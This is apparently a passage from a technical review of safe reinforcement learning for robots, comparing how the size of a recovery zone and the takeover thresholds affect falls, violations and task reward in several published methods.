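The clearest test of a shrinking zone used a fourth robot, the two-legged Walker2D, which falls quickly. With PPO alone, it fell about once every 210 steps. Daneshmand and colleagues scaled the distance to reach 1 when the walker falls, whether its body sinks by 0.55 m or tilts by 2 radians (115°). They did ten training runs at each of three maximum radii, all with the same recovery policy. The tilts below are for a walker with its body at normal height.

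| Trigger radius at the end of training | Tilt at takeover | Falls in training | Reward | Late steps with recovery active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 29° | 9,634 | 636 | 27% |
| 0.45 | 52° | 17,722 | 333 | 20% |
| 0.85 | 97° | 29,984 | 283 | 10.5% |
| No recovery policy | never | 37,954 | 848 | 0% |

The recovery policy prevented about three quarters of the walker's falls with the largest zone (first row), but only about a fifth with the smallest. Results varied enough between runs that those with the smallest zone overlapped with those without a recovery policy. By the end of the runs with the smallest zone, the recovery policy didn't begin to act on a toppling walker until the walker had tipped past horizontal.

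The smaller zones also lowered the task reward, from 636 to 283, even though the task policy controlled more of the steps. The extra falls can't fully explain the drop, even though each one ends an episode, because the walker without a recovery policy fell most often and earned the highest reward in the table. The takeovers must also have affected training in some other way. Even the best setting earned a quarter less reward than PPO alone.

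#### When the trigger never fires

Before Daneshmand and colleagues rescaled the distance, it combined metres and radians directly. A walker that sinks without tilting reaches a distance of only about 0.55 before it counts as fallen, whereas one that tips over can reach 2. With the smallest maximum radius they tried, the trigger radius grew from 0.05 to 1.05, so it passed 0.55 halfway through training. From then on, a walker could collapse straight down without triggering a takeover. With the largest maximum radius, the trigger radius passed 0.55 after about a sixteenth of the training.

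Across the runs with this distance, 61% of falls came in episodes where the trigger never fired. The share of falls without a takeover may be higher, because the 61% excludes episodes with an early, successful takeover and a later fall that the trigger missed.

The recovery policy was not to blame. For each trigger distance they tested, Daneshmand and colleagues saved 200 states in which a walker without help had just crossed the boundary. Left alone, it would have fallen from 88 to 97% of them within about 15 to 20 steps. The recovery policy saved it from 96 to 99%. In training, however, the number of falls with this policy stayed between 33,003 and 35,477 at all four radii, not far below the 37,954 without it. (A well-placed trigger doesn't make up for a poor recovery policy, though: with weaker ones, the rescaled trigger led to more falls than PPO alone.)

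#### The other three robots

Daneshmand and colleagues also trained the other robots with a constant radius. A larger radius again means a smaller recovery zone. The entries are average falls over ten runs, and the last row comes from a separate set of runs.

| Radius, as a share of the maximum | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1,400 | 4 | 2,010 |
| 50% | 3,487 | 8,233 | 390 |
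| 75% | 5,038 | 17,854 | 813 |
| 100% | 3,746 | 25,700 | 1,466 |
| No recovery policy | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |

Ant shows the effect of late takeover most directly. Its distance formula gives tilt very little weight, so the trigger depends almost entirely on height. Ant's body is normally 75 cm above the ground, and it counts as fallen at 30 cm. The four radii correspond to takeovers at about 65, 55, 45 and 35 cm. The recovery policy almost always prevented a fall when it took over 35 cm above the fall height, but it usually had little chance when it took over only 5 cm above it.

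HalfCheetah's recovery zone is empty when the radius is fixed at its maximum of 2. The robot counts as fallen once its height has changed by 0.5 m or its body has pitched by 1.57 radians, so the greatest distance it can reach before a fall is √(0.5² + 1.57²), or about 1.65. With the radius at 2, the recovery policy never acted in any of the ten runs, and the robot fell about as often as it did with PPO alone.

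In the main experiments, HalfCheetah's radius also ended at about 2, but the robot fell only 15 times on average because the radius grew slowly. It did not pass 1.65 until about four fifths of the way through training, when the task policy could already keep the robot upright by itself. An empty zone is harmless as long as the task policy never proposes an action that would trigger a takeover, so a boundary that is dangerous early in training is acceptable later.

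Go1 is an exception because its largest zone led to more falls than the next two sizes. From 50% upwards, falls rose as the radius grew and the zone shrank. The robot's geometry suggests why. Go1 stands at 30 cm and counts as fallen at 22 cm, so a straight collapse covers a distance of only 0.08. The radii at 25% and 50%, about 0.04 and 0.075, are just small enough to detect the collapse, while the other two, 0.11 and 0.15, are too large. In a separate set of runs with a much larger radius, the trigger almost never fired, and SafeExplorer reduced falls by a factor of only 1.6 instead of 21.

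### SEVI: takeover when the critic is uncertain

A learned critic can leave similar gaps where it has few records. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu address this with a critic that also estimates how well its records support each prediction, so low predicted risk alone is not enough for the task policy to keep control.

Their critic learns from the same Bellman target as Recovery RL's, but it treats the target as a noisy measurement. It first converts the target from a probability p to ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value. For each state and action the network then returns four numbers. The first, m, is its best estimate on that scale. The others describe the evidence: ν is roughly the strength of the support for m, and α and β describe how much the measurements vary. From these the system calculates

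risk = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

uncertainty = β / (ν(α − 1))

The uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of data rather than randomness in the environment. The recovery policy takes over if either the risk or the uncertainty reaches its threshold. In the simulated block task described below, the thresholds are 0.44 for risk and 0.56 for uncertainty. Suppose two actions both have m = −2, α = 3 and β = 1, which gives each a risk of 0.12. The first has ν = 5, so its uncertainty is 0.1 and the robot executes it. The second has ν = 0.5, so its uncertainty is 1 and the recovery policy takes over.

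During training, a penalty proportional to the size of the error times (2ν + α) discourages the network from assigning strong evidence to a wrong prediction. The penalty applies only to recorded transitions, so it can't ensure that the evidence is weak everywhere else. Shithil and Liu therefore checked this on one kind of failure. They trained the critic on 10%, 50% and 100% of 200 trajectories, and its uncertainty on 50 other trajectories fell as the training data increased.

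The full system has two such critics and uses the higher of their risk estimates and the higher of their uncertainty estimates. Before online training begins, the recovery policy learns from 150–200 demonstrations per task in which a person steers the robot away from a near-failure. Shithil and Liu chose both thresholds using 50 successful and 50 failed trajectories, then kept them fixed. Changing both by 20% changed the success rate by less than 9% in every task.

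The experiments covered three tasks. In Block Plucking, a simulated arm has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block supported. In Transport Nut, it has to carry a square nut to a peg without dropping or jamming it. In USB Insertion, a real arm has to plug in a connector without pressing too hard or entering forbidden areas above a motherboard.

#### How much danger the critic detects

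The detection tests compare SEVI with an ordinary critic that predicts only risk and with an ensemble of separately trained critics. For the shifted conditions, Shithil and Liu changed the appearance and layout of the simulated tasks. They also added distracting objects and moved cables around the real robot.

| Task and conditions | Unsafe trajectories flagged: ordinary critic | Ensemble | SEVI | Safe trajectories not flagged: ordinary critic | SEVI |
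|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block Plucking, familiar | 77% | 86% | 92% | 93% | 94% |
| Block Plucking, shifted | 61% | 63% | 73% | 71% | 88% |
| Transport Nut, familiar | 23% | 39% | 66% | 81% | 83% |
| Transport Nut, shifted | 38% | 34% | 48% | 59% | 83% |
| USB Insertion, familiar | 58% | 82% | 82% | 81% | 86% |
| USB Insertion, shifted | 51% | 43% | 57% | 65% | 91% |

SEVI flagged at least as many unsafe trajectories as either alternative in every row. But in the shifted conditions it missed 27% of them in Block Plucking, 52% in Transport Nut and 43% in USB Insertion, so its zone was still much too small in the unfamiliar conditions that the uncertainty estimate is meant to handle. In the shifted USB task, SEVI improved mainly by raising fewer false alarms. The share of safe trajectories it did not flag rose by 26 percentage points, while the share of unsafe ones it flagged rose by only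 6.

These rates also can't show whether an alarm came in time, because they score whole trajectories. On a normalised scale where lower is earlier, SEVI's average detection time in Block Plucking was 0.29, compared with 0.37 for the ordinary critic and 0.53 for the ensemble. On the real robot the averages were 0.26, 0.28 and 0.37, in the same order, and the gap between SEVI and the ordinary critic was within the variation between runs. These times show which critic raised the alarm first, but without a point of no return for each trajectory, we can't tell whether the recovery policy could still have prevented the failure.

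SEVI was also faster to compute than the ensemble, taking 1 ms instead of 7 ms in simulation and 2.6 ms instead of 8.2 ms on the robot. Both methods were fast enough here because the robots chose a new action only every 20 or 100 ms, but the difference could matter for a faster controller or a larger network.

#### Unsafe events with and without the uncertainty rule

Shithil and Liu then let the task policy learn online and counted unsafe events throughout training. The three versions with a recovery policy all used the same one. For the real robot, each count is an average over three sessions of three hours each.

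| Takeover rule | Block Plucking | Transport Nut | USB Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery policy | 270 | 450 | 56 |
| Ordinary critic, risk only | 220 | 358 | 35 |
| SEVI's critic, risk only | 234 | 360 | 32 |
| SEVI's critic, risk or uncertainty | 154 | 310 | 15 |

With the risk rule alone, SEVI's critic did no better than the ordinary one. With the uncertainty rule, it reduced unsafe events by 34%, 14% and 53%. On the real robot, unsafe events fell from roughly one every 6 minutes to one every 12. The final policy's success rate also rose, from 66% to 83% in USB Insertion and by 4 percentage points in each simulated task.

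Uncertainty was not a good trigger by itself. In total over the three tasks, the rule combining risk and uncertainty led to 31% fewer unsafe events than uncertainty alone and 23.5% fewer than risk alone. A critic with plenty of data about a dangerous action has little uncertainty about the danger, so a rule based only on uncertainty would let the robot go ahead.

Shithil and Liu tested whether the result depended on one style of recovery by repeating the USB task with two recovery behaviours, one for a connector that had hit something and one for a stuck connector. Unsafe events fell from 32 to 16 and from 33 to 15, respectively.

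It is harder to say how much of this comes from the uncertainty estimate itself. Adding a second trigger enlarges the zone if the first stays the same, but lowering the risk threshold would do that too. The fairest comparison would match the two rules on how often the recovery policy acts, and these counts are not matched that way. If the risk threshold stays the same, a second trigger can only increase the number of flagged trajectories, including safe ones. Yet in the shifted USB task, the version with the uncertainty rule left 91% of safe trajectories unflagged, compared with 64% for the version without it. The two versions must therefore have differed in something else as well, perhaps the risk threshold or the trained critic.

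The rule also depends on the danger looking unfamiliar. If the braking car meets its first wet road and the camera shows the water, the critic's uncertainty may rise early enough for the car to stop. But if the car's brake pads have worn down and no sensor measures them, the situation looks just like the training data, so the critic's uncertainty will stay low and the car will hit the obstacle.

Shithil and Liu point out that SEVI can't guarantee zero violations, since both the critic and the recovery policy learn from limited data. The recovery policy's corrections are not always efficient, and control may switch back and forth near the boundary early in training. Another weakness is that when the critic is uncertain, control passes to a recovery policy that also learned from a few hundred demonstrations, so the situation may be just as unfamiliar to that policy.

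### Failure-Aware RL and the length of the lookahead

*Failure-Aware RL* is the most likely place to look for a direct test of lookahead, because its critic has an explicit horizon. Li, Lei and colleagues train a world model on demonstrations of the task and of failures. Before each action, the system uses this model to simulate the next H steps under the task policy and adds up the predicted violations:

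C = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … + γᴴc_H

Here cₖ is the predicted violation k steps ahead. If C exceeds the threshold ε, a recovery policy trained on demonstrations takes over. A violation more than H steps away adds nothing to the sum, whatever the values of γ and ε.

The simulation follows the task policy alone, whereas Recovery RL's critic includes the rescue, so the two need different horizons. In the car example, the task policy holds 10 m/s and covers 1 m per step, so a collision 11 steps ahead means between 10 and 11 m remain, which is enough to stop. A horizon of 11 steps is therefore enough if γ and ε let the violation count, while Recovery RL's critic would need 21 steps.

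However, even with a perfect world model, a horizon that suits one speed makes the zone too small at higher speeds and too large at lower ones. At 20 m/s the car covers 2 m per step, so with the same 11 steps the takeover comes no more than 22 m from the obstacle. The car needs 40 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 13 m/s or more. At 5 m/s it needs only 2.5 m to stop, but the recovery policy takes over more than 5 m from the obstacle.

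Li, Lei and colleagues write that planning a short distance ahead is enough to reduce failures in real manipulation tasks. They don't report results for different values of H or ε, but they do compare their critic with one of the Recovery RL type in four simulated tasks where a robot arm pushes an object or hits a ball. In three tasks, the object must not leave its area or strike a wall, and in the fourth, the arm has to get past a fragile vase. They count the episodes with a failure during a million steps of online training.

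| Task | World-model critic | Recovery RL's type of critic |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded Push | 951 | 1,251 |
| Bounded Soccer | 879 | 1,687 |
| Fragile Push Wall | 3,393 | 4,234 |
| Obstructed Push | 1,915 | 2,175 |

The simpler critic led to more failures in all four tasks, including 92% more in Bounded Soccer, where the ball keeps rolling after the arm has touched it. In Obstructed Push, the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. This is some evidence that an explicit simulation detects danger better when objects move by themselves. But the two critics also differ in their network, their training and the policy whose future they predict, so the result doesn't show that a short lookahead is better than a long one. Li, Lei and colleagues don't separate failures by which policy was acting, so the extra failures could come from missed takeovers, late takeovers or failed recoveries.

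On a real arm, the full system reduced failures by an average of 73% across three tasks, compared with the same training method without a critic or recovery policy. Its failure data probably helped, because it gave the critic examples of the mistakes this particular policy tends to make, which a longer horizon alone would not have supplied. Li, Lei and colleagues collected this data by adding noise to the pretrained task policy in simulation and by steering the real arm by hand into failures it was likely to encounter.

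## When the zone is too large: a task policy that rarely acts

Suppose the braking car's critic learned from records of a car with worse brakes, which slowed at only 2 m/s². That car needed 25 m to stop from 10 m/s, so the recovery policy takes over once less than 25 m remains. The present car brakes at 5 m/s² and needs only 10 m. The recovery policy takes over 15 m too early, but no collision follows, so counting violations won't reveal the error.

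With this critic, the car must keep 2.5 times the necessary distance at every speed, and the extra distance grows with the square of the speed.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance at takeover | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 6.25 m | 3.75 m |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 25 m | 15 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 100 m | 60 m |

After the early takeover, one step of full braking slows the car to 9.5 m/s, and the critic requires about 22.6 m at that speed. About 24 m remain, so the task policy gets control back. The car then follows the critic's boundary instead of stopping 15 m from the obstacle, and it slows by 2 m/s² on average as control switches many times between the two policies. If the task policy holds the car's speed constant whenever it has control, the recovery policy has to brake on 40% of the steps to produce that average. If the task policy accelerates at 3 m/s² instead,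 the share rises to 62.5%.

If the goal is 3 m in front of the obstacle, the car can arrive there at no more than √(2 × 2 × 3), or about 3.5 m/s, although √(2 × 5 × 3), or about 5.5 m/s, would be safe. Starting 25 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, it reaches the goal in 3.3 seconds instead of 2.4. The car can still complete the task because the required distance shrinks as it slows.

A zone that ignores speed can block the task altogether. Suppose the recovery policy acts whenever the car is within 15 m of the obstacle. A car that enters this zone at 10 m/s stops 5 m from the obstacle, 2 m short of the goal. It stays there, because the recovery policy can only brake and the task policy never regains control. A slower car stops even earlier. (A car that enters at 11 to 12.2 m/s would still be rolling when it reached the goal, and a faster one would hit the obstacle. The same zone is therefore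 too small at high speed.)

### What needless takeovers cost

A safety filter can keep a system safe without restricting its task policy, up to a point. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines a perfect safety filter as one that replaces an action if and only if that action would take the system out of the largest set of states in which some policy could keep it safe. A task policy that stays inside this set never triggers the filter, so the filter doesn't reduce its performance. The braking car has such a filter if its boundary is correct, since no other policy could stop it in a shorter distance. A system with a weaker recovery policy needs a larger zone than the perfect filter's, so some of the extra size is necessary, and any beyond that causes needless takeovers.

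A larger recovery zone sometimes barely affects task performance. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that must reach a goal without slipping into lava. A shield uses a model to calculate each action's risk and blocks actions above a threshold, which in effect sets a minimum distance from the lava. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the agent earned high reward early in training and slipped only a few times. Without a shield, it learned a reasonable route but kept slipping. The stricter threshold did little harm, presumably because the agent had enough room to walk around the lava.

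Where the task needs the space, progress slows or stops. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound for the first case. Let η be the rate at which a shield intervenes, Δ the most that an intervention can change the reward at that step, and γ the discount on future reward (not the risk discount). The expected total reward then changes by at most

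ηΔ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 1, a shield that intervenes on a tenth of the steps changes the total discounted reward by at most 10, out of a possible 100 if each step can earn at most 1 point. But the bound includes only the reward gained or lost at the intervention itself. A takeover that keeps the car from ever reaching its goal also loses everything the car would have earned there, so the bound is much more accurate when takeovers slow the car than when they block it from the goal.

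*Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an agent that gets stuck when an obstacle lies on the straight line to its target. The task policy moves the agent towards the target and the recovery policy moves it straight back, so it stays near one point instead of going around the obstacle. This happened even after training had converged. A larger zone can also close a passage. A small robot can fit between two obstacles 4 m apart, but if the zone extends 2 m from each obstacle, it leaves no room to pass.

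#### Lost exploration

A zone that is too large is hard for a critic to correct. Where the zone is too small, the task policy eventually causes a violation, and the critic's estimate rises. But the recovery policy replaces harmless actions in an oversized zone every time the task policy proposes one. Recovery RL's critic learns only from executed actions, so it gets no direct evidence that the proposed action would have been safe.

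*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a shield can narrow exploration. The shield relies on a model of the environment that the system learns during training. In most environments, it led to about as many violations as a shield with exact knowledge. But with two of the methods for estimating the model, the agent found the goal by following a few narrow paths. The paper concludes that the agent also needs to explore states the shield forbids. This advice is hard to follow safely with a recovery zone, since the agent can't tell in advance which forbidden states are harmless.

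The task policy also has less data to learn from. In SafeExplorer, the main update uses only the steps that the task policy controlled, and Daneshmand and colleagues note that the variance of this update is roughly inversely proportional to the number of those steps. If the recovery policy controls 90% of the steps, the update uses only a tenth of them, and its random error is about three times as large as it would be with all of them.

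#### Scores that favour inaction

A summary score can hide all of this. When Thananjeyan and colleagues calculated their ratio of successes to violations, they added 1 to both counts to avoid dividing by zero. A robot that never moves therefore scores 1, while a robot with 100 successes and 200 violations scores about 0.5. They also tuned every algorithm to maximise this ratio, which on a hard task could favour a zone in which the task policy hardly acts.

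Their separate counts suggest this mostly didn't happen. Recovery RL completed the task about as often as the next best algorithm, or more often, in every simulated domain except Object Extraction with the moving obstacle. That domain also has the longest lookahead, 8 steps for the model-based version. Early takeovers may have contributed to the lower success count there, but the counts don't show how many takeovers were unnecessary.

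### SafeExplorer with a constant radius

Daneshmand and colleagues measured reward as well as falls in their runs with a constant radius. The first row shows the smallest radius, which gives the largest recovery zone. The last row shows the main runs, in which the radius grew during training. Each entry is an average over ten runs.

| Radius, as a share of the maximum | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah falls | Ant reward | Ant falls | Go1 reward | Go1 falls |
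|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3,053 | 1,400 | 990 | 4 | 2,852 | 2,010 |
| 50% | 2,272 | 3,487 | 1,322 | 8,233 | 5,409 | 390 |
| 75% | 3,154 | 5,038 | 724 | 17,854 | 5,558 | 813 |
| 100% | 3,904 | 3,746 | 469 | 25,700 | 5,817 | 1,466 |
| Growing | 3,855 | 15 | 2,698 | 866 | 5,509 | 830 |

Ant is the clearest case of a zone that is too large. With the largest zone, it fell only 4 times in 8 million steps, but its reward was 990, little more than a third of what it got with a growing radius. Ant gets 1 point for every step on which it stays up, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a robot that stands still gets 1,000 points minus a small penalty for moving its joints. The standard deviation across the ten runs was only 2 points. In every run, the robot had most likely learned to stand, or to let the recovery policy keep it up, but not to walk.

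Shrinking Ant's zone by one size raised the reward by a third but increased the number of falls from 4 to more than 8,000. Shrinking it further lowered the reward, because the robot fell too often to learn much. No constant radius gave Ant both a useful gait and few falls.

On Go1, the largest zone gave the most falls and the lowest reward, so a larger zone isn't always safer. The trigger distance includes tilt in radians, so at the 25% setting a tilt of about 0.04 radians (just over 2 degrees) is enough for a takeover. At 50%, the robot can tilt by about 4 degrees. An ordinary stride probably tips the body past 2 degrees quite often, and every takeover carries some risk, since up to 3% of Go1's recoveries in the main runs ended in a fall. A zone that triggers the recovery policy at nearly every stride can therefore cause more falls than it prevents, although Daneshmand and colleagues didn't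 test this explanation directly.

With smaller zones, Go1's reward kept rising, from 5,409 to 5,817, while falls almost quadrupled. This is the expected trade-off, but it covers only three of the four settings.

Zone size had little effect on reward in HalfCheetah. The smallest zone never triggered, so its reward of 3,904 points is what the robot earns without a recovery policy. The largest zone gave 3,053 points and fewer than half as many falls, but rewards varied so much between runs that the difference in reward may be due to chance. Walker2D doesn't fit a simple trade-off either, since its largest zone gave the highest reward of the three sizes.

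Daneshmand and colleagues also varied the maximum radius for the comparison method they call Recovery RL, which uses the same trigger formula but a different training rule. On HalfCheetah, they doubled the maximum from 2 to 4, with the radius again growing steadily. The recovery policy can no longer act once the radius passes 1.65, which then happened after about 41% of training instead of 82%. Average reward rose from 1,500 to 3,544, and average falls dropped from 2,852 to 1,557. The spread between runs was larger than either fall count, so the drop in falls is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that takeovers can disturb learning, and that a policy that learns badly also falls more.

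### Strict and loose thresholds on a cart and a drone

*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* tested a learned zone at different sizes. In its first task, a cart balances a pole while moving to a goal position on a track that extends 2.4 m to either side of the centre. A mistake occurs when the cart leaves the track or the pole tilts more than 0.41 radians (about 23 degrees).

For a given state and action, the critic in this system predicts how many steps the recovery policy would need to bring the cart almost to a standstill with the pole nearly upright. The prediction is a distribution, and the system uses the average of its worst tenth. The recovery policy takes over when this average exceeds one threshold even for the recovery policy's own best action. It hands control back when the average for the task policy's proposed action falls below a second threshold. A lower threshold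 means a larger recovery zone and, in effect, a stricter speed limit, because a faster cart takes longer to settle.

| Takeover above | Return below | Mistakes | Share of goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 steps | 30 steps | none in any run | very poor |
| 70 steps | 30 steps | at most 27 per run | about 70% |
| 70 steps | 70 steps | far too many | better than with the strict setting |

With the strict setting, the cart made no mistakes but rarely reached a goal. With the loose one, it reached more goals, but the researchers call its safety record catastrophic. They considered the mixed setting the best compromise. An ordinary goal-seeking algorithm without a recovery policy reached about 98% of the goals, so even with the compromise, the cart missed more than a quarter of them. Changes of control also delayed the cart on its way to the goals it did reach.

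#### Goals at the edge of the zone

Most of the lost goals were near the ends of the track. Under the mixed setting, the success rate for each combination of starting position and goal fell towards both ends. When the cart started too close to an end, the recovery policy kept control most of the time.

Their settings explain why. A second critic predicts how close the cart will come to a limit, on a scale from −1 at the centre of the track to 0 at its end. If the prediction is above −0.1, the system treats the risk as maximal and the recovery policy takes over. A value of −0.1 corresponds to 2.16 m from the centre, which is also exactly how far out the goals extend. The cart has to come within 5 cm of its goal, so to reach the outermost goals it must stop in a strip 5 cm wide without the critic's prediction ever rising above −0.1. Loosening the time thresholds wouldn't help, because the recovery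 policy takes over above −0.1 regardless of them.

The second task gave the opposite result for coverage. A simulated drone has to fly to positions inside a box without leaving it or tilting too far. The drone reached almost as many goals as it would have without a recovery policy, though with more variation between runs, and made at most 7 mistakes in any run of a million steps. The same margin begins 2.7 m from the centre of the box, the outermost goals are at 2.6 m, and the drone only has to come within 25 cm of them. This leaves it 35 cm of room in each horizontal direction, compared with the cart's 5 cm. The two tasks differ in many other ways, but the comparison suggests checking before training whether the goals lie inside the zone, because the task policy cannot learn to fix that problem.

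On the drone, the researchers tried thresholds of 10 and 20 steps and found that equal thresholds were safest, whereas on the cart the mixed setting had been the best compromise. The right zone size and the right form of the switching rule both differed between the two machines.

### Starting with a large zone and shrinking it

A beginner needs protection that an experienced policy does not. The usual remedy is therefore to start with a large recovery zone and shrink it as the task policy improves. In SafeExplorer, the trigger radius at update u of N is

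d = d₀ + d_max × (u − 1)/N

where d₀ is the small starting radius and d_max sets how far it grows. For Ant, d₀ is 0.01 and d_max is 0.4. At first, a change in height of a centimetre is enough for a takeover. By the end, the body can sink by about 41 cm, almost to the height that counts as a fall.

On Ant, the growing radius earned twice the reward of the best constant radius, with about a tenth of the falls. On HalfCheetah, it reduced falls to 15, compared with 1,400 for the safest constant radius. It does better because the recovery zone starts large, which prevents falls while the task policy is at its worst, and later shrinks, which lets the policy practise the movements that walking requires.

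Over whole training runs, the recovery policy acted on 7.8% of the steps for HalfCheetah, 27.6% for Ant and about 13% for Go1. By the end of training, the rate had fallen to zero for HalfCheetah and Ant and to about 5% for Go1. Ant's takeovers lasted 159 steps on average, or about 8 seconds of simulated time, compared with a quarter of a second for HalfCheetah.

#### Does the shape of the schedule matter?

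Daneshmand and colleagues compared several schedules on Ant, with a larger maximum radius of 0.56. Each entry is an average over ten runs.

| Schedule | Reward | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 2,938 | 1,058 |
| Logarithmic growth | 3,055 | 1,120 |
| Four jumps | 1,601 | 5,796 |
| Constant at the maximum | 305 | 30,305 |
| No recovery policy | 289 | 33,984 |

Steady and logarithmic growth performed equally well, within the variation between runs. Growth in four jumps led to more than five times as many falls and about half the reward, likely because each jump exposes the task policy to a wide range of postures it has never had to handle, whereas gradual growth adds a few at a time. A sudden change also reduced the reward in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding*, when the system first updated its shield after 1,000 episodes. The reward then recovered as the policy adapted.

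The constant schedule in this table is a weak baseline. Ant counts as fallen once it has sunk by 45 cm, so a collapse can't be detected with a radius of 0.56, and the results are close to those without a recovery policy. The steadily growing radius also passes 0.45, but only after almost four fifths of training. The runs with smaller constant radii are a fairer test of whether Ant needs a schedule, and the growing radius performed better than those too.

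#### When a constant does as well

On Go1, the growing radius did not clearly outperform a constant one. A constant radius at 50% of the maximum gave nearly the same reward as the growing radius (5,409 compared with 5,509) and fewer than half as many falls. At 75%, the two were level on both measures. At 100%, the constant radius earned about 300 points more but led to 1.8 times as many falls. Daneshmand and colleagues conclude that the schedule's main benefit on Go1 is avoiding the search for the right constant.

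That benefit matters if the search happens on a robot that can break. One training run at each of the four constant radii would cause about 4,700 falls on average, compared with 830 for a single run with the growing radius. If the search can be done in a good simulator, a tuned constant radius may be the better choice for a robot like Go1.

A schedule has its own settings, however, including the maximum radius. Daneshmand and colleagues chose each maximum by the rule of thumb that it should be large enough for the recovery policy to stop acting during normal movement toward the end of training. They didn't search systematically for the best value. A much larger maximum left Go1 almost unprotected.

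The radius also grows with time regardless of how well the task policy is doing. In one variant of SafeExplorer, Daneshmand and colleagues left out the part of training that teaches the task policy to copy successful recoveries. On Ant, the recovery policy then acted on nearly every step throughout training, even though the radius grew as usual. The robot learned to balance for short periods but never got away from the states that triggered a takeover. It fell about 35,000 times and earned a reward of only 174. A high intervention rate is therefore a warning sign and does not mean that the robot is safe.

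#### Shrinking a learned zone

All these schedules changed the radius of a hand-designed zone. The equivalent with a learned critic is raising the risk threshold ε during training. At γ = 0.8, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.3 shortens the lookahead for an inevitable violation from 13 steps to 5. Raising ε works only where the critic's values rise gradually towards danger, unlike those of the car's exact critic, which jump at the boundary.

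A learned zone may also shrink without a schedule, as the critic's early overestimates of risk fall. Actions just outside the zone can contribute to this, because the agent executes them and the critic then trains on data in which no violation follows. A neural network tends to give similar scores to similar actions, so the scores just inside the zone may fall too, and the boundary can gradually move inward. This process can stall wherever the task policy stops proposing actions near the boundary, so a designer who relies on it should track the intervention rate and the task reward together. If the rate stays high while the reward stays flat, the zone may be too large, although a task policy that has failed to learn would produce the same pattern.

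## Violations caused by the recovery policy itself

In Recovery RL's Object Extraction domain, the recovery policy was already in control during at least 95% of the violations. The critic had predicted danger, but the blocks toppled anyway. Some takeovers may have come too late for any policy to help, while in other cases the recovery policy may have had enough time but chosen the wrong actions.

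### Which policy was in control

Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded which policy was acting when each violation happened. The table gives the share of violations that happened under the recovery policy. It leaves out Navigation 1 and 2, where violations were very rare and the published numbers don't match their caption.

| Domain | Model-free recovery policy | Model-based recovery policy |
|---|---|---|
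| Object Extraction | 95% | 98% |
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Image Maze | 72% | 58% |
| Object Extraction, moving obstacle | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot | 0% | not run |

Thananjeyan and colleagues find the high shares encouraging. They suggest that if a good recovery policy is hard to learn, the system could still use its critic to call a human supervisor. That would help only if the call came early enough. In Object Extraction, the lookahead for an inevitable violation is 4 or 6 steps, so a person would have very little time to react unless the robot could safely hold still.

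They also warn that these figures count a late takeover as a failure of the recovery policy. For example, when the braking car hits the obstacle under the Navigation 1 settings, the collision would count against the recovery policy even though the policy brakes as hard as it can.

The shares are also hard to interpret without the intervention rate. If the recovery policy acts on 90% of the steps near the blocks, it will be in control during most violations there even if it is no worse than the task policy. If there are 40 violations under each policy, the share is 50%. It falls to 33% if a better recovery policy halves its own violations, but also if a worse critic misses takeovers and the task policy commits 40 more. The difference between 55% and 27% with the moving obstacle therefore doesn't show whether the model-based version recovered better or more often failed to take over when it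 should have.

### How a recovery fails after a timely takeover

#### Errors in the critic

Recovery RL executes the recovery policy's actions without further checks. Since that policy only minimizes the critic's value, it will choose a dangerous action whenever the critic wrongly gives that action the lowest score.

The more actions the policy can choose from, the more the critic underestimates the risk of the chosen one. If 400 possible actions all have a true risk of 0.5, and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest score will be about three standard deviations too low, so the chosen action will appear to have a risk of only 0.2. The effect would usually be smaller in practice because a network gives similar scores to similar actions, which makes its errors less independent. If the chosen action causes a violation, the critic can learn from it only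 afterward.

In Object Extraction, the model-based recovery policy achieved a much higher ratio of successes to violations than the model-free one. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the model-based policy copes better with errors in the critic. This is plausible because it adds up the predicted risk over a plan of about 15 steps, so a single score that is far too low matters less. But the two versions also used different lookaheads, of 6 and 4 steps, so the better result may partly come from earlier takeovers.

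#### From one hazard into another

Even an exact critic can lead the recovery policy from one hazard into another, because the risk discount gives later violations less weight. In Maze, γ is 0.5. Suppose a robot with momentum has two options. The first has a 10% chance of hitting a wall at the next step and is otherwise safe. The second avoids the wall but guarantees a collision with another obstacle 5 steps later. The discounted risk is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for the first and 0.5⁵ = 0.03 for the second, so the recovery policy chooses the certain collision. With γ at 0.85, the risks would be 0.085 and 0.44, and it would choose the first option.

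Gaps in the records can have the same effect. In Object Extraction with the moving obstacle, a second arm sweeps back and forth through the workspace, and touching it is also a violation. If the records contain many examples of toppled blocks but few of collisions with the arm, the critic may give a low risk score to an action that moves away from the blocks and into the arm's path.

#### Unfamiliar states

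A recovery policy often has to act in states that its training didn't cover. For SafeExplorer, Daneshmand and colleagues trained the recovery policies from randomised starting poses. Ant always started face up, but during task training it could also end up face down. Go1 started with its body tilted by at most 18 degrees in each direction, although it can tilt by up to 60 degrees before it counts as fallen. Both robots also started almost at rest, whereas a robot that is toppling when the recovery policy takes over is already moving. Training probably included some of this motion, when a robot dropped from an awkward starting pose, but not necessarily the kind that a failed stride produces.

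Recovery RL's offline navigation data show drives towards obstacles, so they contain few examples of retreats from close range. The critic has to generalise from approaches to retreats. It seems to have done so in the navigation domains, where, at positions just above a wall, it assigned a higher risk to moving down than to moving up. This may be harder when a gripper is touching several blocks.

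#### Actions that are too weak

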